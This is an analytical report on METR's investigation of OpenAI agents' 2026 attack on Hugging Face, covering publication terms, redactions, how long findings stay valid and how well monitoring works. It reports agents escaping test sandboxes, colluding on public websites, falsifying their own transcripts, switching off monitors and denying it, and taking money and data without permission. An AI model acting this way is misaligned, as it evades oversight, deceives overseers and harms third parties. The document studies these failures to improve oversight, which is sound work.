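If the next investigation is worth 100 times as much to an investigator as the sentence, a 2% fall in the chance of being invited is enough reason to cut the sentence. Nobody at the company has to ask for the cut, or even want it. The more an investigator values outside scrutiny, the more the next investigation is worth to them, so good intentions do little to prevent these cuts.

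The same reasoning makes METR's defence fairly credible. A central finding has a high *s*, and dropping it would defeat the purpose of the investigation and ruin the investigator's reputation if anyone found out. A sharp adjective, a borderline anecdote and a third email disputing a redaction all have a low *s*. So softening should appear first in wording and emphasis, roughly where METR admits to making judgement calls. But many small concessions can add up, since most people will read only a summary or a news story, and those depend heavily on emphasis. METR also writes that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". It may well believe this, but an organisation hoping for more invitations would write the same thing.

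The published findings are damaging to OpenAI all the same, and METR did not hide how incomplete OpenAI's first set of transcripts had been.

METR's record with Anthropic is further evidence that it can criticise a company and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey behind it, including its sample size and question framing. Anthropic gave METR access again that August, and much greater access in October. In November, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's research.

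So an investigator doesn't always lose access after criticizing a developer, at least when the investigator is as well known as METR and developers are under public pressure to let outsiders in. A smaller group might not risk such criticism. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because a company that reacted badly to criticism would stop inviting reviewers, leaving no later reviews to count.

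Besides admitting to pressure from the company, investigators could publish a list of the changes it asked for, other than redactions, and mark which ones they accepted. Companies would then have to consider how each request would look in public. An editor with no stake in future access to the company could also make the final decision on disputed wording.

### Two reports on the same day

METR and OpenAI published their reports on the same day. OpenAI had read METR's drafts throughout August, so it could correct METR's mistakes and prepare for its criticisms. METR's investigation informed part of OpenAI's report, but METR did not see that report before it came out, so it could not do the same.

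This is probably why readers have no explanation for the two reports' disagreement about whether agents managed to falsify their records. If each side had read the other's draft, the two sides could have established whether they were describing the same logs.

Each report also leaves out much of what the other contains. METR's report has almost nothing on the matters its terms excluded, such as the responders' decisions and the planned remedies. OpenAI's report covers these, but no outsider has checked its account. It also has little on why one team's warnings did not reach the leaders who needed them, a question an outside investigator would have had good reason to press.

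METR explains how OpenAI selected the evidence, how complete it was and how often the AI analysts got things wrong. It also gives far more detail than OpenAI on how the agents organised themselves. For example, when agents' own tasks already seemed lost, one recruiter pressed them to try experiments that might end their runs. OpenAI's report covers the security failure in more detail, but neither report gives an independent account of how OpenAI handled its early warnings.

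When the company and the outsiders publish together, the company can't spend several days shaping the story before the outsiders are allowed to speak. Joint publication would work better if both sides first exchanged near-final drafts and had about a week to correct errors and add a short note on any remaining disagreements.

### METR's later terms with Anthropic

METR's two most recent kinds of work at Anthropic show how much publication rights can vary in practice. One reviews the company's own argument about risk, and the other measures how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Neither is an incident inquiry, but an investigator might have to accept similar terms after an incident.

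| METR's work | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Cut raw reasoning excerpts to thirty and removed some technical details |
| Review of a section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact any part or veto the whole review | Redacted nothing |
| Study of research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

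The October review had the worst formal terms of the three, yet it was published intact and was not simply favourable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums it up in a heading as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. The November study had better formal terms but had far more removed, most likely because of its subject. An assessment of how well a company has argued its case gives competitors little to copy, whereas evidence of what makes its research faster could be very useful to them.

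METR worked on the November study from 12 August to 29 October and gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic's redactions removed even the detailed description of the data METR had seen. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as replacing that description with a summary. METR says it was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted information, in a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR also included a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss.

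Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other AI developers how to move faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right choice, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

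Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's objection that the public now has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence, so other experts might have read the same material differently.

Both arguments have merit, and Anthropic's is stronger here than it would be after most incidents, because a recipe for faster AI research could do harm if it spread. But a record of who saw an alert and what they did about it would not help a competitor build anything. Transcripts fall in between because they contain both evidence of misbehaviour and the model's way of reasoning. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters, in the story carried by CNA, that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk is a central cause of disputes and redactions.

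METR has also tried to settle such questions in advance. It refers readers to a general policy statement, *Our approach to working with AI companies*, for the principles it now follows. According to CNA, METR proposed on 14 October that developers accept timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

The November study largely met those two conditions, since METR published it a week after finishing the assessment and was open about how much was missing. But readers could not check the main evidence. Openness about redactions helps readers judge how far to trust a report, but a company can agree to it and still remove almost everything. Investigators also need a limit on what the company may redact. The narrower redaction right in Anthropic's October agreement with METR partly meets this need.

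A company with good reason to keep evidence from its rivals could still show it to someone else bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz takes up a suggestion by Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report. Such a reader could check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusions without revealing it to competitors. After an incident, the same reader could also compare the first draft of the report with the final one.

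## Judging how long the findings stay valid

A sound finding can go out of date in four ways. New evidence can change the account of what happened, and may show that the finding was wrong. The developer can withdraw or replace the model. Engineers can change the systems around the model and close the route it used. Companies or governments can make their decisions before the report arrives. The last three leave the finding accurate about the past but less useful to anyone deciding what to do next.

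### New evidence

METR's account of the Hugging Face attack changed a lot while METR was writing it. METR kept a record of the team's progress by the end of each of its three visits to OpenAI.

| Visit | What METR had established | What it still did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | Nothing it was confident of | How OpenAI had chosen the evidence, and how much was missing |
| 5 and 6 August | Roughly when things happened, what kinds of message the agents sent, and how they reasoned about ethical limits | How sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and which important events its transcripts left out |
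| 15 and 16 August | Who wrote and read the messages, how the big joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified results in their own transcripts | What agents did outside the agreed dates, or to targets unconnected with Hugging Face |

Extra detail is a poor guide to what investigators have missed. The account was much more detailed after the second visit, but the third visit still added the falsified transcripts, arguably the most worrying finding. METR had a better guide when it checked how many messages it could trace to an author, because this showed that the team had seen only a minority of the activity.

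The published report also mixes findings of different ages. METR based most of its analysis on the final set of transcripts but did not have time to rerun everything. For example, its finding that agents knew they were doing something unintended comes from searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts. METR tried to mark these cases in footnotes.

The biggest changes came from outside the agreed dates. On 4 September, nine days after METR and OpenAI published, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, the activity began in May, and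 OpenAI had known about it for weeks without disclosing it publicly.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the posts in late August by searching the open web. Their evidence against OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to the company, and server logs traced much of the traffic to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many others use. OpenAI settled the matter on 5 September by acknowledging what it now calls the "wiki incident".

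Nightingale's account needed extending within five days. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes agents leaving links for one another on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and trading more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Other agents used access keys that people had left exposed to query the FBI's public crime statistics. Byrd said some of the activity happened before or after the period covered by the first report. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) gives a slightly lower count. OpenAI had not responded when Fortune published its list, so the list was based only on the outsiders' evidence.

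*OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself disclosed the next discoveries in late September. The company said its agents had posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online. Agents had also read US Census data with publicly available keys and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI paused training and said its wider review would take months.

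Some results have since come out. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, based on Fortune's reporting, says that by October OpenAI had a public page listing 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had just added four from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and spent from it to complete a task. In another, a model downloaded 147,451 rows from an organisation's private tables and did not tell its evaluators.

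None of this contradicts METR's findings. METR had said that earlier activity and other targets were out of scope, and it reported several OpenAI researchers' remark that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. But the later discoveries change the lesson of the attack. The outside researchers believe that the agents on the wiki and the other sites were a separate group, which had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from anything. Anyone who concluded in August that a better sandbox would stop agents from colluding would have had to reconsider in September.

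The new cases also bear on how training produced the behaviour, a question that METR's terms excluded. In one of the June incidents, a model got round a block on a government website and took 24 years of hospital-bed data. The AI grader marked some of the resulting answers right and others wrong, without consistently flagging how the model had got them. On 11 September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had suggested that graders like this might help explain the Hugging Face attack, because a grader that misses cheating rewards it. The hospital-data task is a documented example of that mechanism from the relevant company and month, but one task does not prove his explanation.

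### When the model is replaced

OpenAI had stopped using its internal research model four days before it reached an agreement with METR, so METR's findings about that model were out of date before the work began. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the successor to the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about the time the two reports came out.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a different internal model, the one that regained administrator access on 19 July, belongs to the same family as Astra. It regained access six days after METR's end date. No outsider therefore examined the part of the incident most relevant to OpenAI's next product.

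Findings about what models rarely or never do are especially easy to keep relying on after they go out of date. In the 44 incidents METR collected in May 2026, no agent had effectively disabled monitoring. In the July transcripts, METR found only weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes two new cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code and told the programmer that it had not.

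OpenAI does not know whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring, and says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. Two cases are also too few to show how often this happens. METR's earlier findings are still true of the runs it examined, but readers can no longer rely on them to describe OpenAI's agents.

A finding about one model can fail to hold for another of the same age. In the July attack, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Later that month, AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had invented several identities to put pressure on a software maintainer, so the veto doesn't show that agents willing to hack a server are generally reluctant to manipulate a person.

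New models may also make an inquiry's methods obsolete. METR relied on agents writing out their reasoning at length. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that Astra performs better than its predecessors but obscures more of its internal processes. If that trend continues, investigators who copy METR's approach a year from now may have much less written reasoning to examine.

### What the doubling time tells an investigator

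METR's estimates of AI progress give a rough idea of how far models move during an inquiry. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task and then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of

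2^(*t*/3.6)

The Hugging Face intrusion ended 44 days (about 1.45 months) before publication, which gives a factor of 2^0.40, or roughly 1.3. The table adds two longer inquiries and shows the results for a doubling time of seven months, which METR found in its original data for 2019 to 2025.

| Time from event to report | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
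|---|---|---|
| 44 days | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| One year | 10 | 3.3 |
| 20 months | 47 | 7.2 |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters over six weeks but changes the 20-month figure more than sixfold. The underlying measurements are uncertain too. In January METR (2026) put the upper limit for the recent model Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times its central estimate. The change during the Hugging Face inquiry was therefore smaller than the uncertainty about a single model. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It also warned that the trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks.

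Progress on benchmarks may not match progress at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR's update also found weaknesses in models' judgement. When models tried to design new evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

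Even a perfect measurement of how much capability had grown would not show how much of a finding had expired. A developer can quickly make a finding about one flaw obsolete by fixing it, even if capability hasn't changed. If nobody read an alert because it was nobody's job, that problem can persist however capable models become. Time horizons also don't measure a model's inclinations, so a more capable successor might behave better or worse.

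The factor is most useful as a warning about findings that models failed to do something. As far as METR could see, agents in the July attack never managed to alter earlier entries in their transcripts or trigger container resets on purpose. These findings describe the limits of a model's ability, and they become a weaker guide to the next model with each doubling.

Findings also start to go out of date when the incident happens, even if the investigation begins much later. The earliest Claude incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. At METR's current rate, AI models' time horizons would have grown about fourfold in between.

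### When the surrounding systems change: the Uber inquiry

Engineers can make a technical finding out of date without changing the model. When OpenAI replaced its package server on 6 July, it closed one route to the internet, and the agents found another within two days. Knowing about the first flaw no longer helped to stop them, but it was still useful to know that agents would look for a way out.

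A much slower inquiry into a road death shows the same split. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates both road and air accidents and does not assign blame, took 20 months to reach its conclusions.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her first as a vehicle, then variously as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never predicted her path correctly. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to rely on the operator to take over.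 The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

By November 2019, much of this no longer described the cars Uber was testing. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim to the NTSB that its new software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had also made the Volvo's built-in emergency braking available during tests, put a second operator back in each car, and begun monitoring operators' attention in real time. The city had removed a decorative brick path on the central reservation that looked like a place to cross.

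The NTSB's findings about organisations had lasted better. It concluded that Uber's testing division had an inadequate safety culture, with weak risk assessment and little supervision of its operators. Uber could review recordings of operators at work but rarely did. The NTSB also found that Uber had not prepared for automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. That finding applies to any company that asks a person to watch an automated system for hours.

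Outside Uber, very little had changed. Arizona had no process for checking safety plans before it allowed tests, and the NTSB criticised it for still not having developed one. Federal regulators let developers choose whether to submit a safety assessment. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2020), was still replying to the NTSB's recommendations about these assessments in March 2020, two years after the crash.

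The NTSB's six recommendations reflect what was still worth fixing. Two went to the federal regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle agencies, and one to Uber. None involved changing how the car recognised pedestrians. The one to Uber was to finish setting up its safety management system.

This is partly a result of the NTSB's method. Because it reported so late, it could see which problems Uber had already dealt with, and it used three of its 19 findings to assess changes made after the crash. It credited Uber's addition of a second operator and attention monitoring, but said only that these changes began to address the failures of oversight. AI investigators could assess fixes in the same way, even on a much shorter schedule. By the time they publish, the developer will usually have fixed something, and readers need to know which problem each fix addresses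 and which problems remain.

### Decisions that come before the report

Companies and governments often can't wait for findings. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, records that Alabama had opened an official investigation by 23 August, three days before METR and OpenAI published. According to The Next Web, fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence. According to the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by Mowshowitz, Sam Altman told him in August that OpenAI had also paused Astra's training for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run while it worked on safeguards.

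Acting early was reasonable in each of these cases. An order to preserve evidence does not depend on knowing the cause, and it keeps the evidence available to the inquiries that will look for the cause. A company can end a pause if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared. Writing permanent rules on early evidence is riskier, because legislators may build them around a detail that later proves wrong or unimportant. The early record can be muddled. For example, the OECD's AI-generated summary runs together incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and could make readers think all three had attacked Hugging Face.

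OpenAI read METR's drafts from 1 August and could use them when deciding what to do about Astra. The public and the states had to wait until 26 August, roughly when Astra launched. Investigators who know that a decision is coming should ask at the start for permission to brief the people who will make it.

### Which findings last longest

These cases suggest a rough order, from the findings that go out of date soonest to those that last longest.

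| Kind of finding | Example | What makes it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| A particular flaw or route | How agents got through the first package server | A repair or a rebuild |
| What a model failed to do | Agents did not manage to alter earlier transcript entries | A more capable model, or more time |
| How often a model does something | Agents rarely tried to deceive people | A new model or new training |
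| A pattern across several groups of agents | Agents that find one another share ways to cheat | Training that removes it |
| An organisational failure | OpenAI did not connect its early warnings | Reform inside the organisation |
| A gap in outside oversight | Arizona did not review plans for test cars | A new rule, properly applied |

Later evidence has strengthened the finding that OpenAI missed warnings. In August, the known lapses involved a few signals about one server. It has since emerged that months of activity on other websites went unreported, that OpenAI took until August or September to find several incidents from June, and that in several cases agents launched software with monitoring switched off. The agents and technical details differed with each discovery, but all of them showed OpenAI's weakness in noticing and acting on what its agents did.

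OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts in June and July, so The Next Web's claim that automated detection had not caught a single breakout at OpenAI or Anthropic is too strong. After the first alert, staff let the run continue. Better monitoring would not have fixed that decision, which makes the organisational finding more important.

Some findings about behaviour have also held up well. METR found that agents questioned whether the attack was ethical and then carried on. The model that spent from the cryptocurrency wallet considered whether it had permission, decided that the money was probably abandoned, and went ahead. The model that took the hospital data raised doubts at several points but did not stop. Neither case involved a message board or an attack on Hugging Face, so the pattern does not seem to depend on those circumstances, though it may not apply to models with different training.

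But organisational findings can expire quickly too, because a company can change a publication policy almost as easily as it can patch a server. In early September The Next Web criticised OpenAI for publishing general categories of risk while withholding particular incidents. That was fair at the time, but OpenAI promised a disclosure framework on 5 September, and by October it had a page listing 19 incidents. The criticism stayed accurate for about six weeks, less time than some technical findings do.

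How long a finding stays valid seems to depend on how hard the problem is to fix and who would have to fix it. Uber could change its software alone and had a strong reason to. Changing its safety culture took longer, and nobody at Uber could write Arizona's rules. So the findings that last longest are often the ones nobody has acted on, and a report that still applies years later may reflect neglect as much as good investigation. Automation complacency has lasted for a different reason. It is a fact about people, so it still applies to other companies after one company has addressed it.

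### Balancing speed and depth

Taking longer over an inquiry makes its findings more likely to be right, but also more likely to be out of date when they are published. Anthropic withdrew its verdict on its first three incidents after 41 days. The NTSB's conclusions about Uber's car were careful and still useful, but they came far too late to serve as a description of the car.

METR and OpenAI openly faced this choice between publishing sooner and waiting for more data. METR had offered to publish without the broader data it wanted, provided it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted at first but then supplied more data, which delayed the report by about two weeks. By the doubling-time arithmetic, a two-week delay amounts to a factor of about 1.1. What METR learned on its third visit clearly justified that delay, but it would not be worth spending another year studying how often the same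 model misbehaved.

Investigators can publish an interim report with the facts that other organisations need to protect themselves, such as which kind of system was involved and what it reached, and leave motives and causes for later. In the Uber case, the NTSB issued a preliminary report in May 2018, about two months after the crash. It described the switched-off Volvo functions and the reliance on an attentive operator, but didn't name a probable cause. Other companies testing cars could therefore check for the same weaknesses 18 months before the final report. In July, Anthropic made the mistake of including a verdict on its models' alignment in what was really an interim report.

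Interim reports and the claims in them need dates. OpenAI posted its first statement on 21 July and added a dated update about its outside advisers on 29 July, so readers can tell what the company was saying at each stage. METR put the month in the title of its study of research acceleration at Anthropic, which makes the study harder to quote in 2027 as if it were current. If a company fixes a flaw between the first draft of a report and the last, the report should give the date of the fix.

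A finding should also state the conditions under which it holds. "Agents rarely tried to deceive people" is memorable but easy to misuse. A safer version would be: "In transcripts from 7 to 13 July, an AI search found few signs that the research model or GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deceive people during hacking tests. This should be checked again for any later model, and for agents that expect a person to review their work." This version is clumsier, but anyone who reads it after Astra's release can see that it does not cover Astra.

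Updates work best when investigators decide in advance what will prompt an update. METR's time-horizon page is a good model in one respect, because it keeps the original 2025 calculations beside the newer ones so readers can see what changed. But METR says it updates the page periodically and may skip some models for lack of capacity. An incident report needs a firmer commitment, such as a review after six months and another whenever the developer releases a major model, fixes a flaw named in the report or discovers a related incident.

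Replaying an incident on new models is the most direct way to check whether a finding about behaviour still holds. Anthropic and AISI have both shown that newer Claude models can act differently from Mythos 5 in the same scenario. To repeat this check over several years, a developer has to preserve the test environment and starting transcripts, and record every change to them. It should also keep some scenarios unpublished, because a future model may have been trained on public accounts of the Hugging Face attack before it is tested on a replay.

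METR could not run these replays for the July attack on its own, because OpenAI holds both the transcripts and the research model. Unless OpenAI runs them or invites someone back to do so, METR's findings about agents' behaviour will not be updated past August 2026, while the models keep changing.

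## Reading a report against the interests of those who use it

Once investigators publish, people with something to gain or lose argue over what the findings mean. In *Crisis exploitation* (2009), a study of how governments and their critics behave after major emergencies, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell call such arguments framing contests. Both sides try to escape blame, strengthen their position and promote policies they already favoured. To do so, they dispute how serious the event was, who is responsible and which policy should follow.

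All three disputes were under way within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement calling the attack "an unprecedented incident". But Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reports that security specialists at the Black Hat conference in August said agents leaving their test environments was nothing new.

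The argument about blame began with the headline of OpenAI's 21 July disclosure, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The two companies were working together by then, but the headline omitted that one company's agents had broken into the other. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

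OpenAI's two publications of 26 August also differ in ways that affect blame. OpenAI writes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and in the technical report that they "could have". Only "should" implies that somebody fell short. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world in the blog post, which implies that more is coming, but "an outlier scenario" in the technical report, which implies the opposite. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned these differences, but a reader can support a harsh or a lenient view of the company by choosing which document to quote.

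The outlier description is less convincing now that OpenAI has found its agents colluding on public websites and listed 19 incidents, which makes the general behaviour look much less rare. The description may still fit the exact combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

### The competing readings

The table quotes people who hold the main readings of the July attack. Snehal Antani runs the security company Horizon3.ai and spoke to Axios. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, and is quoted in The Western Journal's *Tech Giant Details How Its AI Went Haywire*. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, co-sponsored a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, and Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him on his plans for the next Congress. David Sacks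 chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, and Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his post of 13 September. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity.

| Party | Reading | Evidence offered | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "warning shot" | Its own logs and later tests of its safeguards | Blame, legal liability and the release of new models |
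| Hugging Face | Defenders should "have a capable model you can run on your own infrastructure" | Commercial models refused to analyse the attack | Its business is hosting open models |
| METR and Redwood | It is "very valuable to bring independent researchers in at an early stage" | Their account improved with each visit | They do this kind of work and need invitations |
| Ajeya Cotra | "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" | The number of agents, their cooperation and their tampering with records | Works at METR, which studies loss of control |
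| Snehal Antani | The labs' "fear-mongering" is causing "a collective eye roll" | A similar breakout in 2019 | Sells security products built on agents |
| Brendan Steinhauser | "Voluntary promises are not enough" | OpenAI's own admissions | Campaigns for binding rules |
| Ted Lieu | "reasonable guardrails on AI" | A record of lax oversight by government | Sponsors legislation and holds elected office |
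| David Sacks | "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" | The leading labs can slow down by themselves and already face liability | Advises a president who opposes stronger AI rules |

Several of these readings are compatible. Hugging Face's is about a defender's tools and METR's is about how to investigate, so both could be right. The readings conflict directly only on whether the attack was new and whether companies need more rules.

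The "50%" in Cotra's reading attracts attention, but it has no agreed scale. Cotra's argument starts by comparing July, when more than a thousand agents pursued joint projects that outlasted individual runs, with six months earlier, when a typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved one agent editing a test so that its work would pass. Cotra thinks that another jump of this size might lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, and that agents will probably be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

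METR's findings support the comparison. The rest is a forecast, which evidence about July can't settle, and METR did not include it among the report's core takeaways. Anyone who cites "METR's finding" that AI is halfway to a takeover is presenting one investigator's personal impression as the organisation's conclusion. The forecast at least has a date, so people can check it.

### Would OpenAI's monitoring have caught the attack?

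OpenAI says that if the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August had covered the tests in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team "more than a day" before the breach. The company suggests that this would have given staff time to act. The claim was useful to OpenAI, which was about to release a more capable model. It is also an admission, because OpenAI already had monitors of this kind before July and had not applied them to these tests. Steinhauser used the same report to argue against leaving companies to monitor themselves.

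METR neither confirmed nor rejected the claim. Its terms excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and it had not seen OpenAI's report. METR says in a footnote that OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but these filters are a different safeguard.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote down what they were doing. One described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". The AI researcher Gary Marcus read that passage aloud in a television interview with Brangham and Norris (*Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*) as an example of something any decent monitor should notice. METR also found that the agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, although they were interested in faking other records.

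What the claim means depends on which activity would have triggered the alert, and OpenAI does not say which. The hours in this table come from the times in its technical report.

| Event, in UTC | Before the first file read from a Hugging Face server | Before the first command run there |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | 77 hours | 88 hours |
| First message on the new board, 8 July, 16:01 | 61 hours | 72 hours |
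| Agents run code in the workspace of a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, 9 July, 08:30 | 44 hours | 56 hours |
| Agents share Hugging Face credentials, 10 July, 09:41 | 19 hours | 30 hours |

An alert 25 hours before the first file read would have arrived about 19 hours after agents broke into the Modal customer's workspace. So OpenAI's claim could be true even if the alert would have come too late to protect the first outside victim.

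Hindsight is another difficulty. For its review of past runs, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". OpenAI does not say whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If the system does include them, replaying the July attack tests the monitor on material its builders had already studied.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate alongside the claim. Suppose that a share *b* of runs contain serious misbehaviour, that the monitor catches a share *r* of those, and that it wrongly flags a share *q* of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is then

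*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

A monitor can catch nearly all serious misbehaviour and still produce so many false alarms that tired staff learn to dismiss its alerts. In a hypothetical case where one run in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 95% of such runs but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, only about 9% of its alerts are real.

A correct alert helps only if staff act on it, and after the alert of 27 June they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have stopped the June run if somebody had rated the alert that severe and responders had complied.

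There is also some reason to doubt AI monitors in general. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that METR's credulous AI analysts show how far current oversight tools fall short, and that better ones may need support on the scale of a government. OpenAI's monitor may do better than METR's analysts did, because flagging a suspicious passage is easier than writing a fair account of it. But an AI that accepts other agents' approval as an excuse could make the same mistake in either job.

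To confirm its claim, OpenAI could give outsiders a copy of the monitor exactly as it stood on 26 August. They would run it over everything OpenAI's agents did that week, in the order it happened, and record the first alert and every false one. They could then try it on incidents the monitor's builders had not known about, such as any from June that OpenAI discovered after that date. Finally, they could plant a realistic case without warning the people on call, to see whether anyone stops the run.

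Until someone does this, the claim deserves moderate confidence for agents that write as openly as those in July, and less for newer models. METR and Redwood have since found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in October two OpenAI agents switched off alerts or monitors meant to watch them.

### Do defenders need models of their own?

Hugging Face published its lesson on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), this choice received more attention than the news of an autonomous attack.

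METR, which does not profit when people use open models, had the same problem with OpenAI's filters and calls their removal "crucial" to its work. Its experience supports the lesson, which a sceptic might otherwise dismiss as advertising because the company does profit from such use. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written by a practitioner, similarly warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

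METR's experience suggests another remedy, which is for providers to lift their filters for defenders they have vetted. They would have to do this quickly, because a company under attack on a Saturday can't wait until Tuesday for approval. Lifting the filters would also leave unresolved Hugging Face's other concern, which was to keep attack data and stolen credentials on its own machines.

The evidence strongly supports having a usable model ready in advance, but gives weaker support for requiring it to be open. Hugging Face did not overstate its case, and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. The July attack can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI warns that open-source models will soon have comparable abilities, but it has a commercial reason to stress that risk, just as Hugging Face has a commercial reason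 to stress the benefit of open models.

### Was it just a failure of containment?

Security practitioners have seen agents escape before. In 2019, an early prototype from Antani's company was running on a co-founder's home network when it found the login page for a sound card, looked up the default password on the web and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let it leave the home network and scan other systems. At Armadin, another security start-up, an agent in a simple hacking exercise tried to break out of the machine that hosted the exercise because the flag might be there.

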